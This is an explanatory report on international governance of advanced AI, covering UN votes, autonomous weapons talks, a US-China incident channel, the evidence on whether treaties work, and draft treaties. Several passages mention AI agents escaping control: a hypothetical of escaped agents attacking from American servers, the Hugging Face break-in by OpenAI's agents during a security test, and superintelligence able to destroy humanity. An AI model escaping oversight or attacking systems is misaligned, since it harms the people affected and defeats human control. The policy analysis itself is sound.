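The November vote took place in the Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic and development questions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), a summary of the UN's press release on the meeting, reports that the draft endorses the UN as a place where governments can discuss civilian AI and development, and deals with support for the panel and the dialogue. According to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, Russia sponsored the draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. One of its 13 points calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

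Opponents gave different reasons for voting against this fairly mild text:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly about procedure.

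Russia denied that the draft duplicated other work. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western states of using pretexts to put off important decisions. Cuba said developing countries needed a real part in setting the rules. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the second dialogue.

The vote shows how hard it has become to agree even on a non-binding text, but not that 57 governments oppose international rules on AI. Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland all voted against the draft, and all four have signed the Council of Europe convention. In September, Canada had also joined the call for a global body to oversee AI. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

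Governments are paying more attention to AI. In the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations talked about AI, up from five four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations raised AI than climate change.

The Security Council has discussed AI since 2023 and held a briefing on it in September 2026. In November a Microsoft executive told the Council that it now typically takes less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered software weakness into a working attack, EconoTimes reported. Briefings do not create duties for states, but the Council could order every UN member to act, as it did on the financing of terrorism. It could do so only if neither the United States nor China vetoed the order.

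### Weapons that choose their own targets

The Council of Europe convention and the UN's two new bodies do not cover military AI. Governments discuss it elsewhere, mostly in Geneva, where the main subject is autonomous weapons. Once switched on, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons, whose protocols already restrict landmines and ban blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026, without deciding whether the agreement should be binding.

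Much of the drafting has followed a two-part approach. States would ban weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as a drone that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. They would restrict the rest, for instance by limiting where a weapon may operate, how long it may search and what it may attack.

More than 120 states support a binding treaty. Russia, the United States, India and Israel have all resisted one, and Russia argues that existing law is enough. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any one of these governments can block a result. The General Assembly decides by vote instead, and in December 2024 it approved further consultations on the subject by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against.

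A new protocol would enter into force six months after twenty states had accepted it, and only for those states. No protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore be in force by December 2026, whatever the review conference decided. Armies must still obey the general law of war, but no treaty rule specifies how much human control that law requires.

Nuclear weapons are a separate concern because a faulty AI warning system could lead a government to believe it was under attack. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted another recommendation, its first resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control, as reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

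### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two main host states, held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no inspections, but it addressed a danger that both countries could describe simply.

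In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. If escaped AI agents launched an attack from American servers, for example, Chinese officials might mistake the attack for a US government operation. A quick message from Washington through the channel could prevent retaliation and help both sides stop the agents.

For this to work, the governments need to agree on what counts as an incident. The United States and the Soviet Union set a specific rule in 1971, when each promised to notify the other immediately of an accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Such a rule is much harder to write for AI. If it covered every escape from a test, it would produce many warnings about minor events, but warnings would come too late if it were limited to serious damage.

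The governments also need to learn of incidents before they can report them to each other. During the Hugging Face break-in, an American official with a direct line to Beijing would have had nothing to report, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. The channel will therefore depend on each country's rules for its own developers, and American federal law does not yet impose a general duty to report AI incidents.

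An incident channel only works if the other government answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Governments sometimes cut off contact to show anger during a crisis, when the channel would be most useful.

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese officials have presented the organisation largely as a way to share AI technology and skills with developing countries.

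Many governments want help getting computing power and training. A country that gets them through an international organisation may depend less on a few American companies, though it could come to depend on Chinese ones instead. Wider access would not make the most capable models safer. The organisation could require of its members only what its founding agreement allows, and the United States would have no obligations to it unless it joined.

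### Principles, codes and summits

Voluntary texts come closer than the Council of Europe convention to dealing with the dangers of advanced models. Four of them have been especially influential:

| Text | Who accepted it | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | The OECD's members and several other governments | AI should be fair, transparent, secure and accountable |
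| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | The G7 governments, for developers to follow voluntarily | Test advanced models, report incidents and protect weights |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, so states should cooperate on understanding the risks |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | 16 companies at first, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI | Define intolerable risks, and do not develop or release a model that cannot be kept below them |

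The OECD's principles have had the clearest legal effect. The Council of Europe and the EU both drew on the OECD's definition of an AI system, the EU for its AI Act. In 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles based on the OECD's.

The companies' promise in Seoul is the closest thing to an international rule against building a model that is too dangerous. However, each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. One developer might stop when a model can help a trained biologist make a pathogen, while another waits until it can help a beginner, and both could say they had kept the promise. A company that breaks the promise may lose staff, customers or its reputation, but no foreign government can sue it for the breach.

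The summits have also led to practical work. The *International AI Safety Report* came out of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of public institutes that test AI. The United States, Britain and Kenya were among the founding members, but China was not. Membership gave Kenya access to technical expertise that would have been very expensive for it to build alone. The institutes can compare methods and test models together, but membership does not give Kenya a right to inspect an American developer.

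Political agreement has been less steady. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. A government can leave a voluntary arrangement this way without giving notice or breaking any legal duty.

### Which global interests have protection?

The most detailed treaty duties protect people from harm that their own state could usually prevent, which is a different problem from a danger that no state can control alone. Norway, for example, can stop its own welfare agency from discriminating without China's help. A treaty is still useful because a government may itself violate people's rights, and an international promise makes it harder for a later government to abolish the safeguards.

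Shared knowledge is the best protected global interest. The UN panel can publish its findings for everyone, and the United States cannot close it by voting against it. Early warning is less protected. The United States and China can use their channel to warn each other, but that gives Kenya no right to a warning, even if AI agents are attacking a hospital in Nairobi.

There is almost no binding protection specific to AI against a worldwide catastrophe. Suppose an American company wants to publish the weights of a model that can help a beginner make a deadly pathogen. The Council of Europe convention is not in force, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. The UN panel could describe the danger in its next report. If the company had joined the Seoul commitments, publishing the weights might break them, but other governments could do little more than ask it to stop. They could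 also ask the American government to intervene. They might argue that customary law already required it to do so, but no AI agreement would.

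## Do treaties change what states do?

Suppose the United States joined a treaty against publishing the weights of any model that can help a beginner make a deadly pathogen. Other countries would be safer only if the American government then stopped a company it would otherwise have left alone. Researchers have tried to measure how often treaties change a government's behavior in this way. Most of their evidence comes from fields such as trade and human rights, but three older treaties on dangerous technologies show in more detail why some agreements work.

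### The largest review so far

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Over ten years they reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated treaties' effects statistically, according to Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

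The studies measured outcomes ranging from trade flows to child labour, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic to compare them. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how far chance could shift the estimate. If a treaty seems to cut child labour by 4 percentage points and the standard error is 2 points, Z is 2. Researchers usually treat a value of about 2 or more as unlikely to come from chance alone.

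The results differed sharply by field:

- Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects.
- Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.
- In those five fields, treaties did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, meaning that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.
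- Treaties that many countries had negotiated together tended to achieve less than those from small groups.

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found the largest effects in studies that looked at the time of signing, much smaller effects at ratification, and none at entry into force. The paper suggests that the attention and contact during negotiations may matter more than the legal steps that follow. Another possible explanation is that states outside a treaty gradually adopt the same practices, which would shrink the gap between them and the members.

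*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan the team had published years earlier, lists comparisons by policy field, enforcement mechanism and number of parties, so the researchers probably did not pick these comparisons after seeing which results looked interesting.

However, a Z-statistic mixes the size of an effect with the amount of data. With four times as many observations, the standard error in the child-labour example would fall to about 1 and Z would rise to 4, although the treaty would still cut child labour by 4 points. A low value can therefore mean that a treaty did nothing or that the studies were too small to detect an effect. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge this when they write that many treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", although the title of the PNAS paper is worded more confidently.

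### Who would have complied anyway?

The effects of treaties are hard to measure because governments choose which ones to join. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 50 join a treaty. Forty of those members would have followed its rule anyway, and 45 follow it after joining, so the treaty changed the behaviour of five members and raised compliance among members by 10 percentage points. Of the 50 states outside the treaty, only 10 follow the rule. Comparing the members' 90 percent compliance with the outsiders' 20 percent would wrongly suggest that the treaty raised compliance by 70 percentage points.

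von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined this problem in a rule of the International Monetary Fund that restricts how far governments may limit payments abroad. An earlier study by Beth Simmons had found that governments which accepted the rule mostly kept to it. After correcting for the conditions that led them to accept it, von Stein found that the commitment itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can attract willing states and also hold them to their promises later. They also objected that von Stein's correction depended on strong statistical assumptions.

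Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. A repressive government may sign a human-rights treaty for the diplomatic rewards and expect no punishment for ignoring it. Poirier and Hoffman suggest this may explain one of their strangest results, that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human-rights practices and more child labour. Nearly every state joined that convention within a few years, so researchers also had few non-members to compare with members.

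Changes in measurement may also explain part of the pattern. Monitoring groups now look harder for abuses and count more of them, so a country can improve and still get a bad report. Christopher Fariss corrected for these rising standards in *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (2017) and found that states which had ratified UN human-rights treaties respected rights more. Although his paper predates the PNAS paper, it casts doubt on results that rely on uncorrected ratings. One of the bad results for the children's convention was a fall in ratings based on Amnesty International's reports.

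These problems make the average over 53 treaties a weak guide to a future treaty on AI. Treaties against catastrophes are especially hard to study this way, because success means the catastrophe never happens. The finding on enforcement deserves more weight, since it agrees with the theory that a penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating. But governments may accept penalties mainly for rules they already intend to keep, and a tough penalty in an AI treaty might keep the United States or China from joining.

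Weak enforcement makes it easier for states to miss treaty deadlines. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris climate agreement had submitted new emission plans by September 2025, though the plans were due that February.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to research and cooperation but required no cuts in CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and later amendments required a complete phase-out.

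By the 2020s, countries had eliminated about 98 percent of the ozone-depleting substances they used in 1990. Emissions of CFC-11, one of the most important, fell from roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to about 60,000 in the early 2010s. Most of the remaining emissions came from old equipment and insulating foam.

The Montreal Protocol changed incentives in two ways. It barred members from buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later from selling to them, so a factory that moved to one of those countries to escape the rules would lose its best customers. It also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for their switch away from CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had agreed to the fund.

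Substitutes made all of this much cheaper. Many were not ready for sale in 1987, and chemical companies had cut back research on them earlier in the decade because they saw no market. The prospect of a treaty helped create that market. In March 1988, before the Montreal Protocol was in force, the American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. New scientific evidence of ozone loss had appeared the same month, so the treaty was not the only reason.

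Some of the cuts in CFCs would have happened without a treaty. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controlling CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of well over $1 trillion, even if no other country acted. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts were roughly as large as those governments would have made voluntarily. Their argument is less convincing for the later phase-out in poorer countries, which had less money and more urgent problems. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, reports that some scholars consider ozone a "benign" problem for the European Community, meaning that its members wanted much the same thing.

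Like CFCs, advanced AI has few producers. A treaty could also use trade in the same way, since even fewer companies make the leading chips. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific agreement about the danger, alternative technologies, and money for countries that would otherwise lose out. States could provide similar funding for an AI treaty, but scientists still disagree about the largest risks of AI, and nobody sells a safe substitute that does everything an advanced model can do. Refrigerators work about as well with other coolants, but a company that gave up its most capable model would lose the capabilities its customers pay for.

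Foreign laboratories can also detect illegal CFC production by measuring gases in the air, but a secret AI training run releases no gas that they can measure. In 2018 scientists reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although new production was supposed to have ended. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again.

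### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 may be one reason the number is not higher. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the system built on the treaty "one of the clearest historical analogues" for governing advanced AI.

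The treaty is a bargain between two groups. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their arsenals but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb either. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these members do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

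About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Comparing members with non-members can't show how much of the treaty's apparently near-perfect record is due to the treaty itself, because a government that wants a bomb has an obvious reason to stay out.

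Kennedy's forecast cannot show what would have happened without the treaty either. Many countries that could have built a weapon relied on American protection instead, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes. The treaty still made that pressure easier to apply, because Washington could demand that a government keep its own promise. Inspections also gave warnings, as in 1992, when inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. But inspectors missed a large secret programme in Iraq because they were visiting only the sites Iraq had declared. The IAEA gained wider powers after that failure.

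The IAEA can only report a violation to the UN Security Council, which then decides what to do, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out. The Council's sanctions have not persuaded North Korea to disarm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that critics of the nuclear model for AI often cite the agency's difficulties with enforcement. Enforcement would be even harder against the United States or China, which can both veto Council action.

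Some features of AI make inspection more promising. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. To critics who object that AI is intangible software, Belfield replies that training the largest models takes huge, expensive facilities and a lot of electricity, and that inspectors could monitor this process much as they monitor uranium enrichment. This reply depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress, and Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made large data centres unnecessary.

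The nuclear comparison also fails once training ends. A thief who wants a second bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, but copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. Inspectors can tell power-station fuel from weapons-grade uranium by measuring enrichment, whereas the same AI model can repair a hospital's software or attack it.

Nuclear states accepted limits partly because they were frightened. Finke cites Kennedy's reported view that the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis had been at least one in three. Many AI researchers and executives have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but no government has faced a comparable AI crisis.

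The Non-Proliferation Treaty did little to restrain the states that already had nuclear weapons. The world's arsenal grew from about 38,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. A similar AI treaty might keep advanced models out of dozens of countries while American and Chinese developers kept racing each other.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has 189 parties but no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where a veto may block action.

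The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention. After signing, it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which operated partly through institutes that looked civilian and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the illegal programme in 1992.

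The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had little to do with the American decision to give up biological weapons. President Richard Nixon had already renounced them in November 1969. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and its officials saw little military use for germs that were hard to control and might give weaker enemies a cheap means of mass killing. The convention may have discouraged other governments, and no state now openly defends having such weapons, but nobody knows how many would have built them without it.

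Accusations are hard to settle without inspectors. The United States alleges that Russia and North Korea have violated the convention, and Russia accuses the United States of the same over laboratories in Ukraine, according to Finke. In 2022 the Security Council voted down a Russian request for an investigation. States spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

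AI developers have secrets of this kind too, so their governments would probably raise the same objection. AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons only when the largest models are being trained, because the data centres needed are hard to hide, whereas a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. Removing the safeguards from a copied model takes far less equipment and would be as hard to detect as work in a small laboratory.

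The comparison is least encouraging on military value. The Soviet Union cheated on a weapon that the Americans thought they could do without. A government would be even more tempted to cheat on AI, which can help with espionage, cyberattacks and the design of other weapons, and it would expect its rivals to cheat too. A ban on dangerous AI with no way to check compliance might therefore restrain only the governments that were already willing to stop.

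The convention's broad wording has helped it keep up with new technology. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention and a Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis for requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. States would only need to clarify this, but according to the article, they would probably find it difficult to agree on new or expanded duties. Parties to a broadly worded AI treaty could have the same difficulty whenever a new kind of model appeared.

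### How long would an AI treaty take?

The table counts from the first formal draft for the two weapons treaties, and from the first negotiating session for the two ozone agreements.

| Treaty | Negotiations began | Opened for signature | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 5 years 8 months |
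| Vienna Convention on ozone | January 1982 | March 1985 | September 1988 | 6 years 8 months |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |

If governments began negotiating an AI treaty in December 2026 and moved as fast as they did on the Montreal Protocol, it would enter into force in January 2029. At the pace of the Biological Weapons Convention, it would take until August 2032. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took longer than the time that has passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so a model too dangerous to publish today could have open equivalents long before January 2029.

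The Montreal figure also understates how long the process took, because negotiators could build on five years of earlier talks. Ozone loss was slow enough to leave time for those talks. Finke contrasts its roughly linear pace with the exponential pace of AI, and concludes that an AI agreement should impose its restrictions at the start and settle the conditions for relaxing them later. Inspection systems also take time to develop. According to Belfield, the IAEA's first rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the full nuclear regime took decades to build.

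States can move much faster when few of them have to agree. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to settle the text of a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It entered into force that October. But they had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and they left underground tests out of the treaty because they could not agree on inspections.

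A disaster can also speed up treaty-making. The nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not tell other countries until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. A new treaty requiring states to report such accidents quickly was in force by 27 October. The duty was modest, and governments had already drafted guidelines on the subject. An AI treaty could also take effect quickly after the first serious accident if states had prepared a text beforehand.

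## What would a binding agreement on advanced AI contain?

Governments that wanted a treaty ready before a serious AI accident could start from existing proposals. Researchers have published several outlines since 2024, and one team has drafted a complete text of fifteen articles. Neither the United States nor China has endorsed any of them. The proposals differ on what to control, how strict to be, which legal form to use, which states to include and when the limits should end.

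### Uses, development or hardware

An agreement can restrict what people do with AI, how companies build it, or who gets the computing hardware it requires. Baker (2024) compares these three control points in *International law and advanced AI*. The rules in the table are examples.

| Control point | Possible rule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | No AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon | Deliberate misuse, and AI in places where a fault would be disastrous | Malfunction or loss of control during a permitted use |
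| Development | Developers must test advanced models and guard their weights | Theft, unsafe releases and some losses of control | Models too small for the rule, and copies already published |
| Hardware | No advanced chips for states that break the rules | Unregulated training that needs thousands of chips | Carelessness by developers who have chips, and misuse of existing models |

A ban on particular uses is the simplest provision to write. The EU's AI Act already prohibits some uses, such as social scoring. But a government can enforce a ban against a bank or an army much more easily than against a criminal with a copied model. A list of forbidden uses would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a security test.

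Baker suggests that states could require developers to protect their models from theft, pass agreed tests before release, or notify other governments before they train an advanced model. A stricter treaty could require those governments to approve the training first. A treaty could also put duties on companies directly instead of relying on national laws, but this is rare, and governments would still have to do most of the enforcement.

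Deciding which models a binding agreement should cover is difficult. Small models rarely pose a global danger, so drafters need to set a threshold and keep changing it as technology improves. They also need to leave some lawful way to develop models above the threshold, because otherwise the agreement would ban them.

Hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy, because officials can count, find and withhold chips. However, a chip rule does nothing about a model already on thousands of computers. It also gives other countries a reason to build their own chip industries, so Baker thinks members would have to restrict the sale of chipmaking technology too.

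### A ban on superintelligence

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

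Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

- Developers may use up to 10^22 operations without permission. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do this in about a week.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the training in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list.
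- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal, with possible exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- People may go on using older models above the limit, but nobody may train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

The ban begins at 10^24 training operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times the limit.

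Member states would have 120 days to place every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s in declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor the chips. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level, so small groups of chips could stay outside these facilities.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty by consensus, with only the United States and China as members at first. A technical body would run the inspections and propose new thresholds. Its director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council would also have to agree to any surprise inspection, so either country could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence services to check on each other.

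A limit on computing power would weaken every year if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after four years 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes about 8 × 10^25, which is four times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips.

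Even Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They point out that American law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, works it out. But the US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. Restrictions on AI research would also affect many people. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

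Critics also worry that governments would abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off or impossible, the treaty would create the surveillance and delay useful medicines without preventing anything.

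The most dangerous part of the draft would allow a member to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities to stop a superintelligence project if sanctions and diplomacy failed, even in a state that never joined. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers reject its use against a threat that is not yet imminent. Members also cannot use a treaty to remove a non-member's legal protection against force. An attack on a project in the United States or China could also start a nuclear war.

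Part of the draft may already be out of date. It mainly controls training, because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that if models could automate much of AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people run them. Models now do most of the programming at the leading companies, so drafters would probably need to include those controls from the start.

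### Shared safety standards

Belfield would let companies keep building more capable models, under common rules. The proposal combines four institutions:

- National regulators would require a risk assessment before very large training runs, and might later require approval. Companies would also have to protect their models, open data centres to auditors and pass safety tests before release.
- An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common standards, check compliance and help members benefit from AI.
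- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the newest AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports in a similar way.
- The United States, its allies and private companies would jointly build the most advanced models. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter, whose cost several American allies helped to cover.

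The regulators would start from a threshold of about 10^26 operations and raise it over time. A training run of 3 × 10^26 operations would be 300 times the legal limit under the MIRI draft. Under Belfield's rules, a company planning such a run would assess the risks, secure its data centre and probably go ahead.

The main objection is that common standards may not make such a model safe. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align very advanced AI with human values. If they are right, an official who approved the training would be guessing whether the model would be safe. Standards could still reduce theft and misuse, because doing so does not require solving alignment.

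*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, offers an intermediate proposal that sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. States would need no common rules for systems with negligible risk. Developers would need a licence for systems with manageable risk. Only an international laboratory could build systems at the next level, so that companies and countries would not race each other. Nobody could build a system with an unacceptable risk until someone found a way to make it safer.

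This plan adjusts the rule to the danger, so officials would have to measure the danger first. Regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 per year, but nobody can yet calculate such a figure for a new AI model. A computing threshold is a poor measure of danger, but rival governments can at least agree on whether a developer has crossed it.

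The proposals also give China very different roles. The MIRI draft makes it one of two governing powers. Belfield expects the International AI Agency to begin with American allies and without China, and considers a joint American-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. An agency of allies would be easier to create, but it could not inspect Chinese developers, the second-largest group. The Secure Chips Agreement would offer China renewed access to advanced chips if it accepted the agency's checks. China might refuse, especially while its rivals were building the most powerful models together.

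### One detailed treaty, or a framework first

The MIRI draft puts its main duties and thresholds in one treaty. States could instead begin with a framework convention and add detailed protocols later. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine possible protocols, on subjects from military AI to profit sharing, and would negotiate one on catastrophic risks first.

Villalobos and Maas argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that a framework convention could keep countries from splitting between two AI treaties. Without one, the United States and its allies might agree on model safety, while China and many poorer countries agree on sharing AI's benefits. The convention could cover both subjects in general terms and leave the disputed details for later.

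The agreements that add detail to a framework convention can take many years to enter into force. The UN climate convention entered into force in 1994, the Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. The first two protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity entered into force ten and twenty-one years after the convention did. The ozone treaties are an exception, since the Montreal Protocol entered into force about four months after its parent convention. Until there is a protocol, governments may also do only the minimum that a vague duty requires.

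Villalobos and Maas therefore prefer a hybrid convention that sets precise duties where states already agree and leaves everything else to protocols. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste worked this way. It set detailed rules for moving waste across borders but left compensation for damage to a later protocol. An AI convention could require states to protect the weights of advanced models and report dangerous incidents, and leave limits on training to a protocol. It could also list the protocols that members must negotiate and set deadlines for them.

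The hybrid is probably the most practical form for a large group of states, but how well it works depends on how much they already agree on. If they share only a general wish for safe AI, the precise duties will cover little, and governments that meet because of a deadline can still fail to settle their disputes.

The thresholds in a detailed treaty may be hard to change. Scher and colleagues address this by letting the treaty's Executive Council amend it. An amendment agreed by the United States and China would bind every member, while the other members could only make recommendations. Kenya, for example, could join under one set of rules and later be bound by different ones. To avoid them, it would have to leave the treaty and give up its larger groups of AI chips.

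### A Security Council resolution

The UN Security Council could avoid the delay of ratification. If it finds a threat to the peace, it can make a decision that binds all 193 UN members and overrides their other treaties. Such a decision needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members. Any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

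The UN Security Council usually deals with particular crises, but it has sometimes made broad laws for every state. It passed resolution 1373, on the financing of terrorism, seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2004, it passed resolution 1540, which required all states to ban private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. This was shortly after a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan was exposed for selling nuclear technology to several countries.

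A resolution on AI could require every state to stop companies from publishing the weights of any model that can help a beginner make a deadly pathogen. Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw helping private groups get biological weapons. But a company that publishes a general-purpose model usually does not intend to help such a group, so a new resolution would have to cover publication itself.

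The veto makes this method much better suited to rules against private misuse than to limits on the leading developers. The United States and China both want to keep biological weapons from terrorists. But either could veto a limit on its own companies, and the Trump administration opposes global regulation of AI.

The veto can also keep a bad rule in force. Repealing a resolution that has no end date requires a new Council decision, which any permanent member can block. A computing threshold that had become useless could therefore remain binding because one permanent member benefited from it. An expiry date would solve this, since the Council would have to vote to keep the rule.

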